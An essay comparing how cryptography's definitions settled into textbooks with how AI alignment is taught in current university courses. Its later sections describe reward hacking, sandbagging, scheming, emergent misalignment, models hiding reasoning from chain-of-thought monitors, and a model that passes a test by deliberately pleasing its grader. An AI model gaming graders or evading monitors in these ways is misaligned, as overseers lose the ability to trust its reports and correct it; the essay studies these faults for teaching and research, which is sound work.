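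The philosopher Lydia Patton, in a chapter of *The Kuhnian Image of Science* (Mizrahi, 2018), reads Kuhn as saying that a paradigm is a scientific achievement that becomes a textbook, and that students first rebuild the achievement and then extend it. MIT's 2001 lectures fit this description almost literally. The achievement, the Goldwasser–Micali scheme, has since dropped out of the basic course. Katz and Lindell's third edition covers it in the last chapter, which is optional, and students learn the same definitions from other schemes.

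The reading list for the MIT course in spring 2005 consisted of Goldreich's first volume, the Goldwasser–Bellare notes and twelve research papers. Volume 1 has no chapter on encryption, and the list omitted Volume 2, published the year before. Students depended on the lectures, the notes and the original paper for the definition of secure encryption.

By 2014 the definitions had reached a much more applied class, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Network and Computer Security*, which had lectures on Bitcoin and hashing. Students read the first three chapters of Katz and Lindell for the third session. Two recent courses no longer need research papers to teach the definitions. The course in Beirut requires Rosulek's new edition, and the cryptographer Martin Albrecht spends a whole lecture, *Definitions!*, on what a definition is, with Rogaway's 2004 essay as the main reference.

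Katz and Lindell's book is the most used text for introductory courses in both mathematics and computer science, according to its publisher, Routledge, which gives no figures and has an obvious reason to make the claim. Katz and Lindell's own list of about eighty universities makes it plausible that the book is widely used, but ranking it would require a count of syllabuses that also covered its competitors. The courses described here are too few for that, and three of them are from MIT.

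### Did the books come after agreement?

| Definition | First published | An early teaching text | Katz and Lindell, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure public-key encryption | 1982 | Goldreich's class notes, 1989 | Core |
| Unforgeable signatures | 1984 | Goldreich's class notes, 1989 | Core |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | Goldreich's draft chapter, 1991–92 | No section |
| Secure block cipher, in concrete terms | 1994 | Bellare and Rogaway's notes, from 1997 | Core, mainly asymptotic |
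| Shared-key encryption under chosen-plaintext attack | 1997 | Bellare and Rogaway's notes, from 1997 | Core |
| Authenticated encryption | 2000 | Katz and Lindell, 2007 (optional) | Core |

Kuhn's account requires agreement to come before textbooks. This is roughly what happened among theorists with the definitions of the 1980s. The Maryland list, which dates each paper by its first appearance, includes work in the new style on pseudorandom functions, signatures and pseudorandom permutations by 1985. Goldreich's class notes came four years later.

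Other designers of cryptographic protocols had not agreed to this. When Rogaway went to work at IBM after MIT, colleagues asked him about Kerberos, a service from MIT that lets users and computers prove their identity to each other. No MIT cryptographer had helped to create it. In 1988 the engineer Bill Bryant had explained its design in a play. A developer called Athena proposes a protocol, her colleague Euripides finds an attack, and Athena repairs it, until Euripides has no more complaints and the design is finished. Rogaway says he had learned to be ashamed of exactly this method. He told one of the leading figures behind Kerberos that it had no foundation, and the man apparently called Micali to ask what kind of lunatic he had trained.

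Bryant's play is also a teaching text, and a good one by Kuhn's standards, since it shows a beginner by example how to find and fix a flaw, but it taught a rival way of working. Bellare and Rogaway's definition of authentication took years to catch on, because theorists thought the problem uninteresting and practitioners had no use for definitions. Bellare wrote in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (1997) that a few years earlier hardly anyone except theoreticians had known about provable security.

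By 2003 researchers could leave the explanation of foundations to textbooks. *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), a paper from one of the field's main conferences, refers readers to Goldreich and to the Goldwasser–Bellare notes for what makes a system "good", then moves on to its own subject.

So Goldreich's texts recorded an existing agreement, while Bellare and Rogaway were teaching definitions that much of their intended audience had not yet accepted. Their notes probably helped to create the later agreement, but it is hard to say how much, because papers and standards were spreading the same ideas. For authenticated encryption, the standards seem to have mattered more. According to Rogaway, by 2012 Wi-Fi networks were using one such scheme and an internet security standard permitted another. Katz and Lindell moved the subject into the core of their book in 2014.

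### Shared examples

Cryptography's textbooks did not converge in the 1990s, contrary to what Kuhn's account predicts. A student who read Stinson and a student who read Goldreich learned different definitions and practised on different problems, much like students of two competing schools.

Kuhn's account fits the books and courses of the last twenty years much better. Albrecht introduces block-cipher security by having the class propose definitions and then breaking them, much as Katz and Lindell do for encryption. One of his counterexamples, the half-encrypted block, comes from Goldwasser and Bellare's notes. His chosen-ciphertext game refuses to decrypt a ciphertext only after it has issued that ciphertext, as in the strongest of the four versions of the definition. He states security in both concrete and asymptotic terms, and Katz and Lindell's third edition has a section on each.

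Part of this agreement comes from the authors' training, since Rogaway studied under Micali and Lindell under Goldreich. Several books from one school are weaker evidence than the same number of independent books. Rogaway adds that provable security dominates research far less in Europe than in the United States, and that the cryptanalysis of shared-key ciphers has flourished in Europe, Israel and Japan but has never really caught on among American academics.

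The core that the textbooks share is also narrower than the field. Goldreich's course plan gives zero-knowledge proofs five lectures, as many as encryption, and Rosulek's textbook now has a chapter on them. Katz and Lindell's 2020 table of contents has no section on them. Kuhn allowed for some divergence as students specialise, but these texts already differ at the introductory level.

### The history that students get

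Kuhn expected textbooks to simplify the past, and a small classroom example supports him. Albrecht spends three slides quoting, almost word for word, Rogaway's account of how definitions suddenly appeared in 1982. The slides omit Rogaway's footnote about the forerunners and instead include a note that Goldwasser and Micali won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Nobody intended to mislead anyone, and a slide has little room for footnotes, but students who see only the slides won't learn about the forerunners.

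Kuhn said that science students read hardly anything except textbooks until late in graduate school. The reading lists at MIT and Maryland depart from this by including original papers, but all the papers belong to the line of work that led to the present definitions. Neither list has anything from the separate community that analysed protocols by logic and algebra, treating encryption as a sealed box, so a student could read every paper on both lists and never learn that this community existed. It grew out of work by Danny Dolev and Yao, and Rogaway thinks cryptographers were wrong to exclude it from their conferences.

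*“Textbook Science” before and after Structure* relates Kuhn's complaint to the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte's distinction between teaching a science historically, in the order people found things out, and teaching it as a system of conclusions that follow from one another. Most science textbooks still present a system, which hides the role of accident where the evidence left researchers a choice. Katz and Lindell mix the two approaches when they discuss rejected definitions. Students see that other definitions were possible, but they see them as mistakes that reasoning can correct.

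### Definitions that did not settle

If a paradigm is secure, researchers shouldn't have to keep arguing about what its basic terms mean, and in encryption they mostly don't. The HMAC dispute was about what a theorem guaranteed, and few people have proposed replacing the chosen-plaintext game with a definition based on a different idea.

Definitions for more complicated tasks have been less stable. When two computers agree on a temporary key for one conversation, Bellare and Rogaway's definition gives the adversary control of every message between them. The adversary may also learn the keys of other conversations and take over some of the participants. It then picks one conversation, receives either the real key or a random one, and has to say which it received. One version of the definition required this test to be the adversary's last move. Charles Rackoff then found that a key could pass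 the test and still be unsafe in some applications, since a real attacker can continue after seeing a key in use. Allowing the adversary to continue after the test solved the problem.

They also had to say which two participants were supposed to share a key. Otherwise the adversary could win by asking one participant for the key it shared with the other. They first required the two participants' records of the conversation to match. In the next paper they required only that some rule for pairing participants exist, a choice Rogaway regretted almost immediately. A later version gave each conversation an explicit identifier. Rogaway concludes that definitions "emerge, change, and die more than people think."

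In 2004 Rogaway wrote that cryptography was in "a sort of 'crisis of complexity'" because definitions and proofs for ambitious protocols had become too long to be convincing. Kuhn used "crisis" for the period before a paradigm falls. But Rogaway was interested in solving the problem with a general framework for writing definitions, which would extend the approach of the 1980s. So the crisis he described looks more like a hard puzzle within normal science than the start of a revolution.

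### Objections from historians and philosophers

Matthews (2022), in *Thomas Kuhn and Science Education*, argues that teachers rushed to adopt Kuhn's account while many philosophers, historians and sociologists were rejecting it. He identifies two basic errors in it: the idea that the world scientists study depends on their paradigm, and the claim that rival paradigms have no common measure. Neither has much to do with the four predictions, so one could reject both and still think that textbooks come after a field reaches agreement and make its past look tidier than it was.

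Matthews's other complaint, that Kuhn's account is too loose, does matter here. Kuhn himself admitted that his book could be too nearly all things to all people, and an account that loose may seem to fit any field. Cryptography fits it only if we choose the community carefully. The theorists around MIT agreed before the textbooks were written, but the wider group of people who designed or taught cryptography in 1995 had not reached an agreement that a textbook could record.

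Historians have also objected that writing a textbook can create new knowledge. Dmitri Mendeleev worked out his periodic table while writing a chemistry textbook. In cryptography, Goldreich discovered while writing his second volume that the definition of a trapdoor permutation was too weak for a theorem he had helped prove seventeen years earlier. Kuhn's account hardly allows for such discoveries, which may be common in fields that depend on proof, where an author who writes out every step is also doing research.

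Karl Popper and Paul Feyerabend had the more basic worry that training in a single doctrine would make scientists dogmatic and stifle new ideas. *Thomas Kuhn, Normal Science, and Education* (2024) replies that a field can maintain several paradigms at once, and that physics education is already more pluralist than people assume. Cryptography has also had several paradigms at once, but they stayed separate, so having several does little for a student who meets only one. The protocol logicians had their own conferences, and so do the researchers who study privacy tools such as Tor, which disguises who is communicating with whom.

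### What trained people fail to see

Ludwik Fleck, a physician, had written about such training in 1935, well before Kuhn. Patton traces Kuhn's "textbook science" to what Fleck called vademecum science, the settled knowledge of the handbook rather than the tentative findings in journals. For Fleck, such books help hold a scientific community together. He also thought that a closed system of opinions resists contradiction, often because "what does not fit into the system remains unseen," a line Rogaway likes to quote.

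Rogaway applies this to himself. In 1987 Ivan Damgård wrote that a theory of hash functions has to consider whole families of them, to avoid programs that have a collision written into them, a problem that also troubled Rosulek. As a graduate student, Rogaway thought Damgård's claim was beyond dispute. In 2006 he pointed out that it was enough to change the theorems. It is useless to prove that if some algorithm breaks a protocol, then some algorithm finds a collision, because a program with a collision written into it always exists. But we can write down a procedure that turns any attack on the protocol into a collision. Anyone who knows an attack then also knows a collision, and the theorem applies to the single, fixed functions that engineers use. Rogaway had missed this because he took for granted that definitions are asymptotic, that they cover non-uniform adversaries, and that theorems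 state what exists.

Authenticated encryption is a similar case. Cryptographers had separate definitions for privacy and authenticity, and assumed that a designer who wanted both could simply do both. Some ways of combining encryption and authentication don't work, but nobody published a definition of the combined goal until 2000.

The same training helped Rogaway see a flaw that other experts had missed. In 2001 the US National Security Agency proposed an authenticated-encryption scheme called Dual Counter Mode. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and so did others. He says he isn't skilled at attacks but understood the definition, and that the agency's designers must not have understood it. Popper and Feyerabend were right that a shared doctrine hides some possibilities, but in this case knowing the definition made the flaw easier to see.

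### Constructed or discovered

A textbook's power depends partly on where definitions come from. In a 2009 talk, Rogaway argued that cryptography owes more to its community's habits of thought than to the nature of its subject. He contrasted this view with realism, which holds that scientists discover what is already there. A realist about physics would expect physicists on another planet to arrive at quarks, but Rogaway doubted that cryptographers there would have arrived at our definition of encryption.

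He names Goldreich as a realist based on *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, though the label fits slightly awkwardly. Goldreich does say that cryptographic research is part of science and that rigorous analysis is the best way to study reality. But Goldreich supports the first claim by pointing out that most researchers in the field regard themselves as scientists, which is a fact about a community, and he calls the restriction to polynomial time a convention.

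The better argument for realism is that people have reached the same definitions independently or by different routes. Rogaway's first example of a great definition is NP-completeness, which picks out the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin arrived at it separately around 1971. Semantic security and indistinguishability look quite different but are equivalent, which would be surprising if a community had simply made up both conditions.

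Rogaway's evidence that definitions are constructed is strongest for the details. Whether the encryption algorithm generates its own randomness or takes a value that never repeats is a choice, and so is whether it also authenticates the address on a message. He goes too far in calling it "pure construction" that secure encryption must be probabilistic. With the usual inputs of a key and a message, it is a theorem that no deterministic scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks, although people chose those inputs. Rogaway comes close to this view himself when he says that good definitions keep a core idea through many variations.

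If researchers discover the core rather than choose it, a textbook can speed up its acceptance or, like Stinson's first edition, leave students to find it later. A textbook could not have made a bad core work, because attacks and failed proofs would eventually have exposed it. Authors have more power over the parts that people choose, where several versions would work and the community mainly needs to share one. Even there, they may mostly preserve earlier choices. For example, Rogaway and his colleagues began developing nonce-based encryption, which takes a non-repeating value, in 2000, and the current version of TLS allows only authenticated encryption of this kind. Twenty years later, Katz and Lindell's third edition still taught beginners randomized encryption and left the nonce-based version to an optional section.

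## Courses and textbooks on AI alignment today

Boaz Barak now teaches AI alignment at Harvard and works on it part-time at OpenAI. He is the former student of Goldreich's whose 2001 simulator got around several impossibility proofs in Volume 1. In 2025 he posted a *Call for suggestions* for his first alignment course, and mentioned that he can't teach from other people's material and has often ended up writing a textbook. One commenter recommended some theory about how an agent can trust the decisions of a more capable one. Barak replied that such questions were close to his background in computational complexity, but he planned to keep the course "very empirical". The commenter answered that Barak hadn't taught cryptography that way, although both subjects have an adversary.

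A newcomer to alignment in 2025 or 2026 could choose from at least a dozen courses and reading groups. We can compare them with cryptography courses by asking which terms they define, which exercises have answers a teacher can check, and which methods they treat as standard.

### Open questions at Harvard

Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) had thirteen weekly lectures for students comfortable with proofs, probability and basic machine learning. In the *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak listed questions that the course might take up. One was how to define terms such as "scheming", "sandbagging" and "reward hacking" precisely. Roughly, a scheming model hides its real aims until it can act on them, and a sandbagging model deliberately does badly on a test. Another was whether alignment means that AI follows instructions, has good values, or something else. Katz and Lindell also begin by asking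 students for a definition, but they have an answer ready, while Barak listed his questions as open.

Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang, three of the students, wrote up the first lecture. It described three ways in which people have tried to say what alignment is:

- Abstract principles, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.
- Good character, where developers train a model to behave as a thoughtful, moral person would. Anthropic does this with its model Claude.
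- A model specification, which is a long document that sets out how the model should behave in many situations, much like a country's laws.

All three describe a target for developers, but none comes with a test that a model could fail as clearly as a cipher fails a security game. A specification comes closest, since anyone can compare a model's behaviour with a written rule, although according to the notes such documents leave gaps and room for interpretation. The class also tried writing specifications. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), Barak reported that the discussion might influence his thinking about future changes to OpenAI's specification.

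Other lectures covered how developers train language models, attacks on those models, AI that helps build better AI, economic effects, military uses, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Barak called the course a "tasting menu" and wasn't sure he wanted to change that. It had no textbook, so students read research papers and essays each week and discussed them online before class. They had to form their own picture of the field from original works, a way of learning that Kuhn associated with history and philosophy rather than science.

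The syllabus lists ten guest lecturers. Four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. The other two came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which study how to contain or detect misbehaving models. Barak disclosed his conflict of interest and said he was trying to include other perspectives, but found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI. Early cryptography textbook authors, such as Goldreich and Rogaway, also taught their own group's definitions, though few worked for companies that sold the schemes they were judging.

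### Experiments in place of problem sets

Barak thought weekly homework would be hard to set in a course like this, so students ran experiments instead. To apply, they had to reproduce a result about "emergent misalignment". Jan Betley and colleagues had found that a language model trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated conversations, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. Edward Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect in much smaller models, using other harmful material such as risky financial advice.

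At the first lecture a student, Valerio Pepe, presented an experiment on whether good behaviour spreads in the same way:

1. Pepe expanded 50 questions about bioethics into 6,000 variations.
2. A small language model answered them with instructions to apply four principles of bioethics.
3. Pepe trained the same model on those answers, this time without the instructions.
4. The model then answered questions about environmental policy, and another copy of the original model scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

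The average alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. In a second experiment, Pepe trained the model on its own answers to 6,000 ordinary prompts with no special connection to ethics. Its alignment score, this time judged by GPT-4o, rose from 76.6 to 87.9, and its coherence score rose from 86.7 to 92.3.

Anyone can rerun these experiments and compare the numbers, so the exercise has a checkable answer. "Alignment" here means the score a particular judge gives when following a particular prompt. Ordinary training raised that score so much that it may reflect better writing rather than good values. Comparing the gains can't settle this, because the two experiments used different questions and judges.

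Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow, writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that he wanted assignments that were "hard to do and easy to verify". Cryptographers want the same of inverting a one-way function. For the midterm, students recreated one of five papers and added a small variation, such as trying a different model. A grader can quickly check whether a group has reproduced a paper's main figure. The variation was partly meant to stop students from simply running an AI coding tool on the paper's original code, though Rinberg expected that better tools might eventually handle the variation too.

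The final project was a paper of five to ten pages, and students could extend a replication or attempt original research. Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) lists nineteen projects. One group reproduced Anthropic's finding that a model can sometimes name a concept that researchers have artificially inserted into its internal activity. The group used a smaller open model, which succeeded 20 percent of the time, but small changes to the prompt disrupted the result. The model was better at judging how strongly the concept had been inserted, with up to 70 percent accuracy. Another group tested "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that supposedly correspond to traits such as flattery, and found inconsistencies that make them harder to use for controlling behaviour.

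Rinberg thinks this kind of checking is a good role for universities, because many papers on AI safety report that something worked without establishing when it stops working. A replication can show that a result is fragile, but not that the researchers named it correctly, since a student who reproduces a graph labelled "deception" relies on the same label they did.

One student project came closer to testing the label. It studied chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, which people hope to monitor for signs of trouble. Monitoring fails if the model wrote the reasoning to justify an answer it had already reached, hid its real reasoning in coded text, or did the work internally. The students proposed three measures to detect these faults and tried them on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have one fault each. Because they knew which fault each model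 was supposed to have, they could tell whether a measure had found it. The measures worked best early in training. Accidental faults may look different from deliberate ones, so success on model organisms is only partial evidence.

### What the students wanted, and the second year

In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), 35 of the 65 students rated the course overall, giving it an average of 4.43 out of 5. They especially liked the guest speakers. The main problem, according to one student, was that the course took current industry work "as gospel" when much of it was speculative. The same student said that putting almost every class on YouTube kept discussions from becoming controversial. Several students wanted more technical lectures or problem sets. One student, asked what background the course required, replied that it "doesn't use any real math". Only 5 of the 32 students who rated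 its difficulty called the course difficult, and none called it very difficult.

These are individual comments on a course that most respondents enjoyed. They still fit the syllabus, which required proficiency with proofs but made little use of it. Barak also had doubts about the balance between technical and philosophical material, although he covered some of the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

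Barak taught the course again in autumn 2026. The lecture notes on Barak's blog (2026) show how much the order had changed:

| Topic | Week in 2025 | Week in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How developers train language models | 2 | 3 |
| AI that improves AI | 6 | 4 |
| Economics | 9 | 5 |
| Reward hacking | 8, with scheming and deception | 6, with grading |

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic lectured in both years, on attacks against AI models in 2025 and on AI's hacking abilities in 2026. The new guests included the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, and John Schulman, who lectured on grading and reward hacking. Second editions often rearrange material, as Katz and Lindell's did, but their chosen-plaintext game stayed in chapter 3 through three editions. No topic in Barak's two schedules has a similarly fixed place as the basis for the rest.

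### Courses with quizzes and exams

Other universities assign more conventional work. Scott Niekum teaches *CS 690S* (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst without a textbook. He tells students that the course surveys how people have tried to design goals for AI systems "rather than adhering to any particular definition of alignment". But it has many exercises with right answers. Students implement known algorithms for 20 percent of the grade and take short in-class quizzes for another 20 percent. They may use AI for everything except the quizzes.

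Several of Niekum's lectures are about inverse reinforcement learning, which works out from somebody's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. Behaviour alone can't determine the reward, because if every outcome has a reward of zero, any behaviour is as good as any other. One method therefore assumes that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to eᴿ, where R is its reward. Suppose a commuter takes route A three times as often as route B. Then

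R(A) − R(B) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

A teacher can mark this answer right or wrong, but the exercise is based on the assumptions that people choose this way and that the commuter's habits reveal what the commuter wants. Many disputes about alignment concern such assumptions, and a student can get full marks without examining them.

Like Niekum, whoever designed the University of Toronto's graduate course on alignment in early 2024 avoided a single definition. According to the course's introduction, the field's norms and research strategies were still being figured out, and many of its basic ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that were hard to absorb. The first half of the course covered idealised agents, such as perfect planners, because their behaviour can be described precisely. The second half covered practical methods for language models. Students had to judge how far the precise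 results about idealised agents applied to the experiments on real systems.

Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping taught *AI Safety* (2026), a summer course of lectures and weekly exercises at the University of Tübingen in Germany. Its module description specifies a project and a closed-book exam. The topics are attacks on language models, false statements by the models, interpretability, alignment and the copyright status of AI output. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) based 40 percent of the grade on eight homework assignments and 25 percent on a final quiz. A teacher who sets an exam must decide which answers are correct, but these courses can take many of them from machine learning and computer security, where the terms were settled before anyone taught alignment.

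In Princeton's *COS 598A*, debates about research papers count for 35 percent of the grade. In each debate, one student presents a paper, two criticise it and two defend it. This is good practice for reading unsettled research, though when a question does have an answer, a student can still argue well for the wrong one. Stanford (2024) opened its introductory course with a lecture called "What Does Safe AI Mean Anyways?"

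Students on Oxford's five-day course *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) spent the first afternoon in a lab on grid worlds, simple simulated environments where an agent moves between squares. They looked at two faults an agent can have: exploiting a badly specified goal, and learning the wrong goal from training. In a small grid world, one can calculate the best possible behaviour exactly and see which fault has occurred. The same exercise with a language model would be much harder to mark.

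### Courses built on theorems

The closest match to a cryptography course may be the University of Pennsylvania's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, taught by Aaron Roth. It begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a common method of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a score to each answer so that the scores predict the comparisons. In the usual model, the probability that someone prefers A to B is

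1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. If 75 percent of people prefer A, the scores differ by ln 3, as in the commuter example.

Roth's reading list then takes up what happens when people disagree. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. With odds of two to one in each case, the scores would have to satisfy

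r_A − r_B = ln 2, r_B − r_C = ln 2, r_C − r_A = ln 2

The left-hand sides add up to zero and the right-hand sides to 3 ln 2, so no such scores exist. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and wrongly predicts an even split on every pair. One alternative, also among Roth's topics, is a maximal lottery, which picks an answer at random so that no other answer would beat it on average. In this example, it gives each answer a probability of one third.

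A student can check every step of this argument, and it exposes an assumption in a widely used method. But its question is narrower than whether a system is aligned, because the lottery still respects the three groups' preferences even if they all want something harmful or can't tell a good answer from a persuasive one. Roth's course also covers oversight, including debates between AI systems and a game in which a machine decides whether to let a person switch it off.

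In Toronto, the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) covers more topics, including the theory of deep learning, game theory, formal guarantees and mathematical models of agency. Its instructor, Yevgeny Liokumovich, tells students that it is unusually easy for newcomers to contribute because many foundational questions remain open. The grade depends entirely on a research project. Liokumovich recommends Dan Hendrycks's textbook, materials from a course called the Iliad Intensive, and the lecture notes of Barak, Roger Grosse at Toronto and Lionel Levine at Cornell. Katz put together a similar list at Maryland in 2002, before he had a textbook of his own.

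*The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) describes a month of full-time study for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. About twenty people contributed to the materials, which include lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions. Much of the content covers specialised theories such as singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. The solutions let people study alone and check their work, as Katz and Lindell's readers do with proofs. But solving every problem on singular learning theory would make a reader better at only one approach to alignment, which few of the other courses teach.

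### A textbook and a reading group

The textbook on Liokumovich's list, Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), treats safety as a problem for society as well as for machine learning. It covers how AI systems work and fail, malicious use, accidents, competition between developers, safety engineering, collective action and international treaties. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, offers the book free online and has turned it into a shorter course. The book gives readers an overview of the risks, organised with ideas from engineering and economics. Katz and Lindell have a different purpose, and devote most of a long book to making a handful of definitions usable.

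Many people first learn about AI alignment in student-run reading groups. MAIA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers an eight-week introduction with small weekly meetings and no work outside them, so there are no exercises to mark. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) covers "outer alignment" one week and "inner alignment" the next. Outer alignment means that the goal developers specify matches what they want, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that goal.

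The summer curriculum differs from MAIA's spring version mainly in its week on interpretability and testing. MAIA dropped "alignment auditing" and general tests of what a model can do and tends to do. It added natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into text, and evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. The descriptions of outer and inner alignment did not change, so in this small example the basic concepts were more stable than the techniques.

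### Seven weeks in Japan

Teachers have published little evidence about how well any of these courses work. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) provides some from a graduate course at a private science and engineering university in Japan. Tan and colleagues had found that Japanese courses tended to emphasise ethics and general knowledge of AI over technical testing. Their own course met for three and a half hours a week for seven weeks. Students studied the basics of machine learning, then generative models, then alignment, including the difference between outer and inner alignment.

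The course involved no programming. For the midterm, each team picked a failure, such as a model stating falsehoods confidently, and sketched how to test for it and reduce it. The final report extended this sketch into a research plan with criteria for success. The instructors graded the clarity of the risk analysis, the choice of tests, the evidence and the communication. These are reasonable things to grade, but grading them requires judgement, and students didn't have to run the tests they proposed.

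Of the 35 students, 19 answered a survey at the end. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. The sixteen are 46 percent of the class, even if every student who didn't respond is counted as not having achieved the goal. But Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured only students' own impressions, and that satisfied students may have been more likely to reply. They gave no test before and after the course, and nobody graded the reports without knowing who had written them. Some students asked for coding or short demonstrations, and the instructors planned to add demonstrations of five to eight minutes. One team's project later became a workshop paper at a leading machine-learning conference, though one success is weak evidence about the average student.

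### Methods that most courses share

The courses overlap more in the methods they teach than in the definitions they use. Besides RLHF and interpretability, many cover scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too difficult for people to check directly. In one proposal, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The table shows which topics appear in the published schedules and descriptions.

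| Course | RLHF | Interpretability | Attacks on models | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| UMass, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tübingen | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oxford, 2025 | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| MAIA, summer 2026 | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Fields Institute, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pennsylvania | Yes | | | Yes |

A blank doesn't necessarily mean that a teacher left the topic out, since some course descriptions are only a few lines long. Still, a student moving from Amherst to Oxford would recognise most of the syllabus. The shared topics are techniques that developers use or hope to use, and ways of attacking them. Every cryptography course covers pseudorandom functions, and students there learn a definition that a function must meet to be called pseudorandom. Alignment students learn RLHF as a procedure instead, and they can carry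 it out correctly and still end up with a model that flatters its users.

### What "reward hacking" means

Reward hacking is a good term to compare because most of the courses need it. Chooi and colleagues illustrate it in their notes with an AI coding assistant that writes the results you said you expected directly into the program instead of computing them. MAIA's *Week 2* introduces the topic with the question of how to get AI to aim for what we care about "rather than for an imperfect stand-in". Hendrycks calls a closely related problem "proxy gaming", where a proxy is a measurable substitute for a goal.

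Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as pursuing "an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behavior". In December 2026 the researcher Alex Meinke offered another definition, after too many conversations in which people had confused reward hacking with reward-seeking. By the definition in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), reward hacking means taking actions that the designers did not intend but that earn a high reward. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on its conclusion. Meinke shows with four examples that a model can do either without the other:

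| | Doesn't think about reward | Thinks about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | An agent in a boat-racing game spins in circles because that scores points | A model writes the expected test results into its code because it decides this will score higher |
| No reward hacking | A model solves a coding task as intended | A model considers the same cheat, but decides that a grader would catch it |

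Cryptographers separated the four versions of chosen-ciphertext security in a similar way, with a case for each side of every distinction. This also helps teachers, because the model in the bottom right passes any test that looks only at its actions.

All these descriptions cover the coding assistant that fakes its results, but they differ on less typical cases. Suppose a developer has seen earlier models fake test results and expects the next one to do it. This is still reward hacking under Meinke's definition, but not under Rogero's, read literally, because the strategy is no longer unexpected. Or suppose a model passes the tests with a correct method that no one had thought of. This is not reward hacking under Rogero's definition, because nothing about it is undesirable. Under Meinke's, the answer depends on whether "intended" refers to the result or to the method. Rogero was writing a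 one-sentence summary and Meinke a short post, so it would be unfair to treat either as a finished definition, but students have little else to rely on.

What counts as reward hacking also depends on which definition a student learns. *Reasoning & Reward Hacking* (2025), a set of slides from a course called Trustworthy AI, lists seven "types of reward hacking", including specification gaming, reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation, and cites the paper each came from. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong goal from training that rewarded the right one. For example, an agent trained on a game where a coin always lies at the far right may learn to run right. If somebody then moves the coin, the agent runs past it and earns nothing. By Meinke's definition this can't be reward hacking, because the reward is low.

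MAIA also teaches goal misgeneralisation under inner alignment, separately from specification gaming, and Oxford's lab treats the two as different faults. Reward tampering, in which a system interferes with whatever calculates its reward, is harder to place. MAIA teaches it under inner alignment, with deception, but it could equally go under outer alignment, since developers who reward a number that the system can change have specified a bad goal. Harvard, UMass and the Fields Institute don't use the outer–inner distinction in their schedules.

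## What alignment teaching materials would need

Katz and Lindell were writing about definitions that other researchers had worked on for twenty-five years. By 2007 a textbook author could draw on:

1. A common form for definitions, the security game.
2. Proofs that some definitions imply others, and examples that separate the rest.
3. Assumptions that many people try to break, such as the difficulty of factoring.
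4. Constructions that meet the definitions.
5. Exercises with right answers.
6. A public way to correct errors, such as Goldreich's online lists.

Alignment researchers have at least the beginnings of each, but rarely several in the same part of the field. Research on debate between AI systems comes closest to having all of them. Many people worry more about whether a model behaves well only because it expects somebody to check, and that problem still lacks even a finished definition.

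### A definition worked in class

The following example lesson is about the statement "this model does not act to please its grader", where a grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. The lesson is invented, in the style of Katz and Lindell's five answers about encryption, but the experiments it mentions are real.

A model can take its grader into account without writing about it, so a student's proposal that the model must never mention a grader in its written reasoning is not enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic about its model Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

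The next proposal is that the model must never cheat to raise its score. Meinke's model is a counterexample. It decides not to fake its test results, but only because a grader would catch it, so it might cheat if it expected a careless grader.

The class then tries a test in which the prompt says that the grader prefers one thing and the user another, and the model must follow the user to pass. But the model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues print a transcript in which a model writes that it should choose the users because graders will reward that, so it passes by trying to please its grader.

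To avoid this, a student suggests changing the model's beliefs before the test. Researchers can do this by training the model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, all written as if some claim were true. The claim might be that the grader prefers one style of Python code. If the model doesn't care about its grader, the student says, its code shouldn't change.

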